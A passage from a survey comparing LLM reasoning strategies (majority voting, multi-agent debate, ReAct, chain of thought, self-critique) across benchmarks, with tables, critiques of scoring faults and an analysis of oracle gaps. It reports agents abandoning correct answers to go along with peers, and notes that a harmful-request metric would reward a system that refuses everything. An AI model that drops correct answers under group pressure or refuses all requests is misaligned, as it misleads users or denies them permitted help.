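A vote does raise accuracy in this model. If five independent answers each have a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 68.3% of the time. If the same agents discuss the question once before voting, the figure falls to 66.7%. The discussion leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged but makes the agents more likely to be wrong together.

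The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments behind them.
- An agent's own probability of being right equals the average among the agents it listens to. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but can fail when each reads only some of the others or when the agents differ.
- All agents revise at the same time, rather than speaking in turn.

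The first assumption matters most because debate is supposed to give good arguments more weight than bad ones. If agents can recognise sound reasoning, right answers will spread faster than the model predicts, but if confident but unsound arguments persuade them, wrong answers will spread faster instead.

The results are stronger evidence for the comparison with voting than for the exact theorem. Across seven benchmarks, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% and the best debate format averaged 73.8%, even though two rounds of debate required about three times as many responses. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting averaged 72.4% and debate 69.9%. With GPT-4, debate and voting scored within two points of each other on all four benchmarks tested.

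Average accuracy among the debaters was fairly steady on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. But on formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, its first-round average was 54.0%, far below the 81.4% that single copies scored on their own, so discussion apparently lowered accuracy in that case. Choi and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens, which may have cut some revised answers short.

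The same study also tested ways to steer debate towards correct answers. Preventing agents from changing an answer once it was right raised accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%, but this requires knowing the true answers, as Reflexion's question-answering experiments did. Two rules that nudged agents towards the previous round's majority raised Qwen's average over two rounds from 73.3% to about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

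### When agents give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a vote among three agents before and after two rounds of debate. They used GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in ten combinations. The table shows the accuracy (%) of five of these combinations.

| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
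| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

On CommonSenseQA, debate was less accurate than voting for all ten teams, even though it used three times as many responses. Some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. On GSM8K, debate improved accuracy for six of the ten teams.

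Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. As with self-critique, this may be because they started with more right answers than wrong ones. But that can't explain Mistral's result on MMLU, where two-thirds of the opening votes were wrong and debate still lowered accuracy.

An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, which suggests that the group's opinion swayed it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The prompt didn't significantly reduce these harmful changes, and in many cases they became more common.

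Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents made helpful changes more often than harmful ones (7.6% of cases against 4.0%). The net gain of 3.6 points is close to debate's overall advantage over a single answer. It also means that the agents weren't just counting answers, which is what the martingale model assumes they do. The two studies used different models and prompts, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A developer can find out which pattern applies, without extra model calls, by saving the opening answers and comparing the vote among them with the final vote.

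### Do better rules or mixed teams help?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the usual protocols give agents the wrong goals. Debaters who must win tend to invent evidence and overstate their case, and those who must agree tend to drop useful disagreements. Their alternative, ColMAD, asks two different models to add evidence that the other has missed, concede correct points and look for flaws in their own claims. Each debater supports its claims with quotations, which a program checks for an exact match before a judge decides.

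They tested it mainly on finding errors in other models' responses. They focused on the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of errors caught) with precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain errors) and gives more weight to recall. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, average scores over ten runs were:

| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 77.3 |
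| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Debate that seeks agreement | 82.1 |
| ColMAD | 83.5 |

The competitive result shows how much the debate rules matter. ColMAD also beat self-consistency with the same number of tokens, and it outscored a vote over up to 28 samples from the two models combined, which levelled off at about 82. This is a counterexample to the claim that voting always does as well as debate, but the margin is small. When Mistral Small replaced Llama as the partner, ColMAD scored 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini alone.

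F2 favors systems that flag nearly everything. In a separate run on one of the three tasks, checking generated mathematics problems, ColMAD had an F2 of 90.1 and an F1 (which weights precision and recall equally) of 78.4. These scores imply that it caught practically every error, but that more than a third of the responses it flagged contained no errors. Its average F1 across the three tasks was 76.3, almost the same as the 76.1 for agreement-seeking debate.

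Results outside error detection are mixed. With 16 calls on GSM8K, ColMAD matched self-consistency, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 it solved six and self-consistency solved four. It had a much larger effect on harmful requests, where attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with eight calls, compared with 31.7% and 15.3% for the two models alone. That measure ignores harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

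ColMAD's other advantage is that it combines models with different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues calculate that a pair of models would make 18–77% fewer errors than the better model alone if they could always settle on the right answer whenever either had it. For debate to be the better method, it must eliminate more of these errors than a vote among the same models would.

Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine votes from the same members. Voting averaged 89.4% and debate 88.4%. Five-agent teams drawn from four models did about equally well either way. Mixing models helped a great deal in some cases, with weak and middling teams beating their own best member by ten points or more, but voting was at least as good as debate at producing that gain.

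Personas are a poor substitute for different models. When Ferreira and colleagues gave copies of a model distinct personas, accuracy on CommonSenseQA was 2 to 4 points lower than with ordinary debate. Three nearly identical personas lowered it even more, so the drop seems to come from playing a role at all. Personas may work better with larger models. Different personas raised the MMLU score of Du and colleagues' GPT-3.5 debaters by three points, and the largest model in the 2026 study also did well with them.

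Another approach is to filter what the debaters read. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a separate LLM pass on only the responses that disagreed with one another and with the majority. Agents also saw the previous vote and a confidence score for each response. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method beat a majority vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points for all four small models tested. The vote seems to have used only one answer per agent, so the filtered debate used more compute, and sampling more answers for the vote might have closed some of the gap.

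### When the vote is wrong

Extra votes add little when answers share the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for this. If $N$ answers are equally reliable and each pair has correlation $\rho$, they are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Nine answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of further answers can bring the total above 2. Different models usually make less similar mistakes, which explains why a mixed group can be worth more than the same number of samples from one model. The formula describes an average of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. It also assumes that the answers are right on average, and on hard questions they often aren't.

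If a model's most common answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the wrong result more certain. On a question with two possible answers, taking the majority of nine independent votes raises a 60% chance of being right to 73% but lowers a 40% chance to 27%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared a single answer with a vote among 64 samples on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on some questions outweighed the losses on others. Voting is therefore still the better choice for average accuracy, but a developer can't assume that more samples will help on a particular hard question.

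Both models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so voting should backfire on fewer questions for stronger models. Even so, agreement among samples doesn't prove that an answer is right. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the study found that the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Debate offers some protection against a wrong majority, particularly in teams of different models. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, these mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But if every model makes the same error, neither discussion nor voting is likely to expose it. In that case, a search result or a failed test is more useful than another answer from the same model.

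## Which strategy does best on which kind of task?

When an agent lacks the information it needs, it does best with ReAct or another strategy that lets it search. When a model can answer from memory, direct answering is usually about as accurate as any other strategy and costs much less. On other tasks, comparisons often give conflicting results, and some of the largest gaps between strategies probably come from faulty scoring.

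### Six strategies on ten benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues published the broadest comparison in April 2026. They gave 761 tasks from ten benchmarks to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B, planning one run of every task under each of six strategies: direct answering, CoT, ReAct, self-critique (which they call "Reflection"), plan-then-execute and ReCode. In plan-then-execute, the model writes a numbered plan and follows it without revising it. In ReCode, the model writes a Python program with placeholder functions and then fills them in. The comparison did not include Reflexion or debate.

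The table gives success rates in per cent, with GPT-5 first and Gemini 3 Flash second. Natural Questions consists of short factual questions, and SEAL of questions about recent events.

| Benchmark | Direct | CoT | ReAct | Plan-then-execute | Self-critique | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 85 / 73 | 70 / 99 | 86 / 98 | 35 / 98 | 85 / 99 | 95 / 81 |
| MATH500 | 86 / 82 | 84 / 76 | 80 / 12 | 75 / 25 | 69 / 15 | 86 / 80 |
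| AIME | 90 / 40 | 87 / 53 | 87 / 3 | 90 / 10 | 75 / 3 | 88 / 27 |
| HotpotQA | 62 / 64 | 58 / 62 | 70 / 68 | 69 / 72 | 67 / 67 | 61 / 64 |
| Natural Questions | 37 / 43 | 26 / 30 | 27 / 31 | 27 / 29 | 29 / 31 | 35 / 39 |
| MMLU | 88 / 90 | 89 / 60 | 89 / 88 | 83 / 56 | 85 / 86 | 84 / 90 |
| GAIA | 28 / 44 | 40 / 54 | 72 / 70 | 68 / 71 | 58 / 60 | 38 / 45 |
| SEAL | 16 / 22 | 34 / 62 | 28 / 62 | 48 / 35 | 46 / 50 | 10 / 25 |
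| Tokens, relative to direct | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

The clearest result is on GAIA, where ReAct raised GPT-5's score from 28% to 72%. One task was to find the first name of the character played in the Polish series *Magda M.* by the lead actor in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*. Direct answering and CoT gave different wrong names. ReAct made seven tool calls, switched from English to Polish search terms and found the correct name. It used about four times as many tokens as direct answering.

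On MMLU, where the model usually knows the answer already, direct answering came within one question of GPT-5's best score.

GPT-5's best strategy changes from one benchmark to the next, as Zhou and colleagues stress, but the winner leads by only one question on each of HotpotQA and SEAL, and two strategies tie for first place on MMLU, MATH500 and AIME. Converting the percentages to task counts shows that, with GPT-5, ReAct solved 470 of the 761 tasks and direct answering solved 447. GAIA accounts for 22 of the 23 additional tasks ReAct solved. On the other 711 tasks, ReAct solved 434 and direct answering solved 433, even though ReAct averaged 14,000 tokens per task over the whole set and direct answering averaged 3,500.

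The average of 3,500 tokens also shows that GPT-5's "direct" answers involved plenty of reasoning. This is probably why CoT cost only 10% more.

### Is ReAct's gain just access to search?

ReAct's 44-point gain on GAIA comes from both its loop and its search and code tools, which only direct answering and CoT lacked. CoT raised GPT-5's score by 12 points without any tools. ReAct beat CoT by 32 points with GPT-5, 16 with Gemini and 12 with Qwen3-Max, but did no better than CoT with Qwen3-30B, so the weakest model gained nothing from having tools. Among the strategies with tools, GPT-5's score ranged from 38% with ReCode to 72% with ReAct. Search was probably necessary for most of the gain, but the strategy also had to use it well. On the Polish television question, for example, ReCode made one tool call and then gave a wrong name.

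An agent can also find the right information and not use it. Another question was about the world's second-largest rice producer in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The reference answer is China, but GPT-5's answer from memory was India. ReAct found the right answer with five tool calls. Self-critique made ten calls, found conflicting evidence and still answered India, using almost three times as many tokens as ReAct.

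On SEAL, ReAct did no better than CoT with any of the four models, and with Qwen3-30B it did much worse (12% against 28%). These results are harder to explain, because questions about recent events should strongly favour search. The scoring program compared the wording of each answer with a reference and fell back on counting shared words, so it may have treated long and short answers differently. With 50 questions, some of the gaps could also be due to chance.

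Tools can lower accuracy when the model doesn't need them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, compared CoT with a calculator-using agent on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with related but irrelevant text added to most versions. They split the agent's disadvantage into three parts by adding one feature at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini the accuracies were:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Change |
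|---|---|---|
| CoT, no tools | 90.7% | – |
| Prompt in the style of tool calls, but no tools | 86.8% | −4.0 |
| Tool calls that return a dummy result | 48.8% | −37.9 |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | +27.8 |

The calculator agent ended up 14.1 points behind CoT, a loss Zhang and colleagues call a "tool-use tax". The 37.9-point step probably exaggerates the harm done by the calling format itself, because a model that hands over a calculation and gets back a dummy result is worse off than one that never called a tool. But the overall loss doesn't depend on that step. It was larger for Qwen3-4B (33.4 points) and about the same for Qwen3-32B (15.6).

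On the original problems, the gap for GPT-4.1-mini was 17.8 points, wider than the average across all versions, so the irrelevant text did not cause the loss. On HotpotQA, the agent trailed CoT by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. Both received the same passages in that test, so the agent's search tool couldn't supply anything new.

Code execution matters much more when a problem is too long for the model to work through in text. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested this by letting two thinking models solve a step with code, then removing code execution but leaving the program and its output in view. Both models scored below 0.5% on what followed, and revising their answers didn't help. On a much deeper version of the problem, a single tool call was often enough for the larger model. Whether a tool helps seems to depend mainly on whether it does something the model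 can't do reliably alone. Running code can be essential for a calculation with a hundred dependent steps, but a calculator adds little on school arithmetic.

### Scores that look wrong

Gemini scored 82% on MATH500 with direct answering and 12% with ReAct. Tool use itself could account for some of that 70-point drop, but the drop is more than twice the largest loss that Zhang and colleagues found, which was with a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini also scored well with ReAct on other benchmarks, with 98% on HumanEval and 70% on GAIA.

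A formatting or scoring fault is a better explanation. Zhou and colleagues told the models to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that frames a formula, and a program then extracted a number from it. Gemini's mathematics scores collapsed under ReAct, plan-then-execute and self-critique. They held up much better under ReCode, which uses the same tools but ends with a separate call that only extracts the answer and boxes it. We would expect this pattern if Gemini often reached the right answer in the tool loops but didn't box it.

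Several other scores point to the same kind of problem:

- Qwen3-Max scored 10% on MMLU with self-critique. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%.
- CoT lowered MMLU scores by 30 points for Gemini and Qwen3-Max and by 22 for Qwen3-30B. Sprague and colleagues found nothing like this.
- GPT-5 did better on AIME (90%) than on MATH500 (86%), although AIME is harder. AIME answers are whole numbers, while some MATH500 answers are expressions that a numerical comparison can miss.
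- GPT-5 solved at most 10% of τ-bench tasks under any strategy, while GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in the original tests. Zhou and colleagues scored the predicted sequence of actions against a reference, which makes it a different test. Their reading of the low scores as a "capability ceiling" is therefore doubtful.

Results from another study support this. In *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the best ordinary strategy scored 92.5% on MATH500 with models of at most 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-Max, a far larger model from the same family, never scored above 56% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The studies used different samples of the problems, and perhaps different thinking settings, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of that size.

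Scoring programs can easily mark correct answers wrong because of their formatting. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that even a program with symbolic algebra systematically missed correct MATH500 answers in unexpected markup, so the study switched to an LLM judge. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint lowers accuracy, and its scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. The answers marked wrong all ended with a source label that the prompt had requested and the program hadn't removed. With the label deleted, all 800 answers were correct and the apparent 38.5-point drop disappeared.

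The HumanEval results are equally suspect. Compared with direct answering, CoT cut GPT-5's score from 85% to 70% but raised Gemini's from 73% to 99% and Qwen3-30B's from 18% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes a strong model's code worse and compensates for a weaker model's lack of ability. But Qwen3-30B scored 96% with ReCode, so its 18% with direct answering can't be a fair measure of its ability. GPT-5's 35% with plan-then-execute, where Gemini scored 98%, is just as implausible. Even GPT-5's 85% is below the 89.6% that GPT-4 Turbo scored in a single attempt in Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 tests. Asking for a Python function inside a LaTeX box may have confused some models, and Zhou and colleagues mention a "format fix" on this benchmark without giving details. GPT-5's drop is therefore weak evidence that CoT harms code.

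The direct prompt told models to answer "directly and concisely". This may also have made models without built-in reasoning perform worse, as a similar instruction did in the tests by Meincke and colleagues.

These faults are large enough to change the rankings. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, Gemini scored 44.8% with ReAct and 48.0% with direct answering. If ReAct had matched direct answering on MATH500 and AIME, its average would have been 55.5%, the highest of the six. ReAct's gain on GAIA is much more reliable, since it appeared with all four models and with GPT-5 was far too large to be noise. ReAct also improved HotpotQA scores with all four models, though by less (4 to 18 points).

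### Do the rankings hold across models?

Zhou and colleagues say that the rankings remain "remarkably stable" across models and conclude that the task, more than the model, determines which strategy works best. Their own table doesn't support this very well:

| Claim | What the table shows |
|---|---|
| ReAct or plan-then-execute is best on GAIA and HotpotQA for every model | True for three models. With Qwen3-30B, CoT ties with ReAct on GAIA and self-critique wins on HotpotQA |
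| ReCode leads on HumanEval for every model | Gemini scored 81% with ReCode and 99% with CoT |
| Direct answering or ReCode is best on MATH500 for every model | True |
| On MATH500, the best strategy beats direct answering by 23 points for Qwen3-30B and by nothing for GPT-5 | Direct answering was the best strategy for Qwen3-30B, so the gap was zero for both |

The last claim was part of their argument that structure compensates for a weaker model. *DeReAct* (2026) offers cleaner support for that idea. It adds a critic and other controls to ReAct and compares the result with plain ReAct on GAIA's 165 validation questions. This raised single-run accuracy by 6.5 points for a Qwen3 model, 4.2 for Claude Sonnet and 1.0 for Claude Opus. The gains were smaller for stronger models, as expected, but the trend is only suggestive because only the Qwen3 gain was clearly more than chance.

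Some kinds of structure make weak models perform worse, however. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), which uses simulated text environments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.8% when it had to follow a plan made at the start, less than when it wrote no thoughts. The same model also did poorly with a single opening plan in the *ReflAct* experiments.

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare CoT, Reflexion, self-critique and debate on the same models. The benchmark combines questions about business and finance with three longer exercises. In the first, the agent interviews a simulated client and recommends a course of action. In the second, the Beer Game, it orders stock for a shop over 25 steps while deliveries arrive late. In the third, it plans staffing and projects for a simulated company. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3 first and GPT-4.1 second.

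| Task | CoT | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information (%) | 82.4 / 86.3 | 82.6 / 85.2 | 79.1 / 83.7 | 79.8 / 86.1 |
| Calculation, medium difficulty (%) | 73.0 / 74.2 | 69.7 / 69.1 | 71.2 / 73.6 | 58.8 / 71.8 |
| Specialist knowledge, hard (%) | 33.9 / 42.3 | 32.9 / 44.3 | 38.6 / 46.2 | 36.7 / 45.8 |
| Judgement under constraints (%) | 57.6 / 75.8 | 72.7 / 75.8 | 51.5 / 72.7 | 60.6 / 75.8 |
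| Consulting interview (score) | 7.12 / 7.15 | 6.38 / 6.47 | 6.75 / 6.61 | 6.45 / 6.75 |
| Beer Game (cost in thousands, lower is better) | 25.4 / 53.6 | 46.7 / 47.3 | 51.0 / 46.2 | 29.6 / 31.7 |
| Company planning (earnings in millions) | 5.82 / 7.77 | 4.32 / 5.42 | 6.20 / 6.97 | 5.12 / 5.83 |

CoT, the simplest of the four strategies, had the best calculation and consulting scores with both models. In the Beer Game, it was the best of the four with DeepSeek-V3 but the worst with GPT-4.1, so a developer who tested only one model could easily have chosen a poor strategy for the other.

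Self-Refine did worse than CoT in the consulting interview and in company planning with both models, which fits the other evidence on self-critique without an outside check. It led CoT by 15 points on judgement questions with DeepSeek-V3, but that lead disappeared with GPT-4.1. The scores in that row are all multiples of 1/33, so the set may contain only 33 questions, which would make the lead five questions. Yang and colleagues let each method use its normal number of calls, which gave the more elaborate strategies extra computation, but they still often lost.

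### Planning, self-critique and debate on a 7B model

Li and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology avoided some of the scoring trouble in their January 2026 study. An LLM judge compared each answer with the reference, and a second method extracted the code when the first failed. They used Pangu-7B, an open-weight model whose thinking mode they could switch off.

With thinking on, the model did better on all nine benchmarks tested. It gained 26.7 points on AIME 2024 (equivalent to eight of its 30 problems), 8.1 on the expert science questions of GPQA Diamond and 1.0 on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.6% without thinking. On HumanEval, thinking raised accuracy from 84.1% to 95.7%, which is further reason to doubt that reasoning generally hurts performance on coding tasks.

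The researchers then tested four strategies that split the work among several calls, still with thinking turned off. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with large, awkward numbers, and ARC-Challenge is a set of hard school science questions.

| Benchmark (accuracy in %) | Direct | Thinking on | Plan-then-execute | Self-critique | Peer debate | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 61.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 67.8 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
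| ARC-Challenge | 86.9 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| HumanEval | 84.1 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 78.7 |
| Mean tokens on ARC-Challenge | – | – | low | low | high | highest |

Planning improved results on code, where the model can lay out a function's parts in advance, but worsened them on science questions, which mostly require the right fact or principle.

Judged debate lowered accuracy on every benchmark while using the most tokens. A likely cause is its prompts, which require the opposing debater to disagree with the first answer and give another, even if the first is right. The judge, which runs on the same small model, then has to recognize when the objection is wrong. Chen and colleagues' competitive debates failed in much the same way.

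Peer debate did not cause this harm. On ARC-Challenge it did almost as well as self-critique but used far more tokens. Its token use was also unpredictable, with a few debates reaching about 70,000. Most tasks used either 2,000–4,000 or 6,000–10,000 tokens. Failures were concentrated in the higher range, and high token use was mostly a sign that the model was stuck.

Self-critique surprisingly improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, even on ARC-Challenge, where the model started at 87% and revision could have made many right answers wrong. Pangu-7B may be unusually good at revision. When three models revised the same set of HumanEval solutions, Pangu-7B's versions passed 92.1% of the time, DeepSeek-7B's 86.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's 79.3%. Some of the gain may instead come from ordinary CoT, because the first call in the self-critique workflow asked the model to think step by step and the direct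 baseline apparently didn't.

Adding these strategies to the thinking mode helped little. In the three combinations Li and colleagues report, planning lowered GSM-Hard accuracy by 1.4 points, self-critique lowered HumanEval accuracy by 4.3 points (seven problems), and peer debate raised ARC-Challenge accuracy by 1.5 points. For this model, switching on thinking was the best choice for code and a good one for the other tasks.

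Self-critique was one of the cheapest strategies here and the most expensive in Zhou and colleagues' study. The Harbin version makes three calls: answer, criticise and rewrite. Zhou and colleagues' version can use tools throughout and repeat the cycle, making up to 45 calls. A strategy's name is therefore a poor guide to its cost, which developers can better estimate from the number of calls and the length of the history in their own version.

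### The missing scores in *Strategist*

A November 2026 study came close to a full comparison. Lu and colleagues built a system that writes new reasoning strategies as code and tested it against 18 existing strategies, including direct answering, CoT, a ReAct loop, Reflexion, Self-Refine, self-consistency and debate. They ran all of them on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with thinking on and off, across 40 benchmarks. The agents could use a terminal and edit files but had no internet access.

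For each benchmark, the appendix reports a score only for the best combination of strategy, model size and thinking mode, chosen on a separate set of practice questions, and it rarely names the strategy. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the best baseline was CoT on the 4B model with thinking on, which scored 86.5%. On BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and SIQA (questions about social situations), the chosen baseline made a single call. These details fit the view that one call is often enough for closed questions, but we can't tell from them how Reflexion or debate compares with CoT.

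The study also adds to the evidence that formatting can distort a comparison. When Lu and colleagues ran the baselines on GPT-5 without changing them, Self-Refine and debate returned malformed answers. The baseline they ran on AQuA-RAT scored 31.0% with GPT-5, far below the 4B model's score. When comparing strategies on a new model, it helps to read a sample of the answers marked wrong before trusting the ranking.

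### Task features and the strategies they favour

In this table, "strong" means several studies with different models agree. "Moderate" means the evidence is fairly consistent but comes from older models or confounded comparisons. "Weak" means a single study, small samples or doubtful scoring.

| Feature of the task | Strategy favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on facts the model doesn't have | ReAct with search | Strong that access to information helps; moderate that the ReAct loop uses it better than other procedures |
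| The agent has to act to learn what to do next, as in a household or an online shop | ReAct; a capable model in a stable setting can plan once and then act | Moderate |
| The model can answer from memory or common sense | Direct answering | Strong that CoT adds little on average |
| Arithmetic, algebra or logic of modest length | Built-in thinking, or CoT for a model that doesn't reason unprompted | Strong |
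| Exact calculation with very many dependent steps | Running code | Moderate |
| Code with reliable tests | Retry against the tests, then Reflexion if plain retries stall | Moderate |
| Code without tests | Built-in thinking; possibly a plan first for a model without it | Weak |
| A failed attempt reveals something useful for the next one | Reflexion | Moderate |
| A solution is much easier to check than to find | A checking program, or self-critique if nobody can write one | Moderate |
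| A closed question and a budget for several attempts | Self-consistency, in preference to debate | Strong for average accuracy |
| Finding errors in another model's work | Debate between different models that must quote evidence | Weak |
| Business decisions over many steps | No consistent winner; CoT is a reasonable starting point | Weak |

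## How much could a perfect choice of strategy gain?

A perfect choice of strategy would probably gain much less than the published figures suggest. Those figures measure the oracle gap, which is the difference in score between the best fixed strategy and a hindsight oracle that counts a task as solved if any strategy solved it. The oracle's score therefore includes lucky successes that nobody could have picked in advance. The same problem arises in choosing among models, and studies of that choice also find that routers capture only a small part of the gap.

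### The 17-point headline

Suppose six strategies attempt the same 100 tasks. If the best one solves 60, and 80 tasks have at least one strategy that solved them, the oracle gap is 20 points. Zhou and colleagues report an average gap of 17.1 points across their four models, but their own table doesn't support that number:

| Model | Best fixed strategy | Hindsight oracle | Gap as printed | Gap by subtraction |
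|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 74.1% | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.1% | 75.2% | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 46.5% | 72.5% | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.7% | 55.7% | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Average | 49.0% | 69.4% | 17.1 | 20.4 |

The Qwen3-Max row probably mixes two kinds of average. Its 46.5% is ReAct's mean over the ten benchmarks, while the other three rows weight every task equally. ReAct solved 51.0% of all tasks, which fits the printed gap of 21.6 points. With that correction, the average gap is 19.3 points, which still doesn't match 17.1. In a second table, which covers the 229 tasks held back for testing a router, the averages are 68.9% and 50.3%, a gap of 18.6 points. The gap is best summarized as somewhere between 17 and 20 points.

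Scoring faults also inflate the gap. If a program wrongly rejects one strategy's answers, that strategy's score falls, but the oracle's score barely changes as long as another strategy gets the same tasks right. Gemini's doubtful ReAct scores on mathematics are an example. If ReAct had matched direct answering there, it would have solved 61.1% of Gemini's tasks and become the best fixed strategy. With the oracle's score unchanged, Gemini's gap would have shrunk from 19.1 points to about 14.

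### Why hindsight flatters choice

One MMLU question in the study describes a dialysis centre and a towel factory that both check their equipment, and asks whether missing a fault or raising a false alarm is the worse mistake in each case. With GPT-5, direct answering, CoT and ReCode got it right, and ReAct, plan-then-execute and self-critique got it wrong. Zhou and colleagues say that extended reasoning led the model to give too much weight to missed faults. That may be true, but if every strategy had a 50% chance on this question, an even split would be the most likely result, and the question would still count as a success for good strategy choice under the hindsight oracle.

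To separate choice from luck, let $p(i,s)$ be the probability that strategy $s$ solves task $i$. Someone who has to choose before the run starts can do no better than pick the strategy with the highest probability, so the ceiling for task $i$ is

$$R_i = \max_s p(i,s).$$

If the runs are independent, the hindsight oracle instead scores

$$U_i = 1 - \prod_s \bigl(1 - p(i,s)\bigr),$$

the probability that at least one of them succeeds.

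Suppose six strategies each solve every task 60% of the time. The hindsight oracle scores $1 - 0.4^6$, or 99.6%, so the oracle gap is almost 40 points. But choosing between the strategies gains nothing, because they are all equally good on every task. Running one strategy six times and counting any success, which is pass@6, would also give 99.6%.

Real strategies do have different strengths, so part of a real gap can be worth pursuing. In this invented example, half the tasks are of type A and half of type B:

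| | ReAct | CoT | Perfect choice in advance | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90% | 30% | 90% | 93% |
| Type B | 50% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| All tasks | 70% | 55% | 85% | 91.5% |

The oracle gap is 21.5 points. Perfect choice in advance would gain 15 of them, and the other 6.5 are luck.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works out this distinction for choice among models, and the mathematics is the same for strategies. The luck on a task is the probability that the best option fails multiplied by the probability that at least one other succeeds:

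$$U_i - R_i = (1 - p_i^\star)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{s \neq s^\star} \bigl(1 - p(i,s)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $s^\star$ is the best option for task $i$ and $p_i^\star$ its probability of success. Luck is therefore small when one option almost always works or when all of them almost always fail. It is large when several options work some of the time.

The formula for $U_i$ also assumes that the strategies' runs are independent. Two strategies that each succeed half the time would score 75% under a perfect choice if their runs are independent, 50% if they always succeed on the same occasions, and 100% if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Chen proves that the individual success probabilities don't determine which case applies. Separate runs of the same model on a given task should be close to independent, so the product formula is a reasonable default.

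### One run can't separate skill from luck

Zhou and colleagues ran each strategy once per task, so each estimate of $p(i,s)$ is either 0 or 1. With these estimates, the two formulas always give the same answer and the luck term comes out as zero, however much luck there was. Zhou and colleagues describe the variation between strategies as "not noise but genuine complementarity", but their data can't establish that.

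Its supporting evidence is that different strategies solved different tasks. For each pair of strategies, the researchers divided the number of tasks that both solved by the number that at least one solved. The highest overlap was 0.61, between CoT and self-critique. However, two runs of the same strategy would also solve different tasks. If a strategy has a 60% chance of solving each task, two independent runs would both solve 36% of tasks on average, and at least one would solve 84%, giving an overlap of 0.43. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would raise this figure. To interpret 0.61, we would need to compare it with the overlap between two runs of CoT.

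The study set the temperature to zero, but runs can still differ because search results change and a provider's servers can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Even if the runs were identical, a success could depend on an irrelevant detail of the prompt's wording. That success would be repeatable on the same task but would be of very little use to a router choosing a strategy for similar ones.

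### How large is the luck?

Chen measured the luck term for 11 open-weight models, using 30 stored responses per question from each model. The best fixed model in this table is the one with the highest average on the same data.

| Benchmark | Best fixed model | Perfect choice in advance | Hindsight oracle | Luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 |
| MATH500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 |
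| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.1 |

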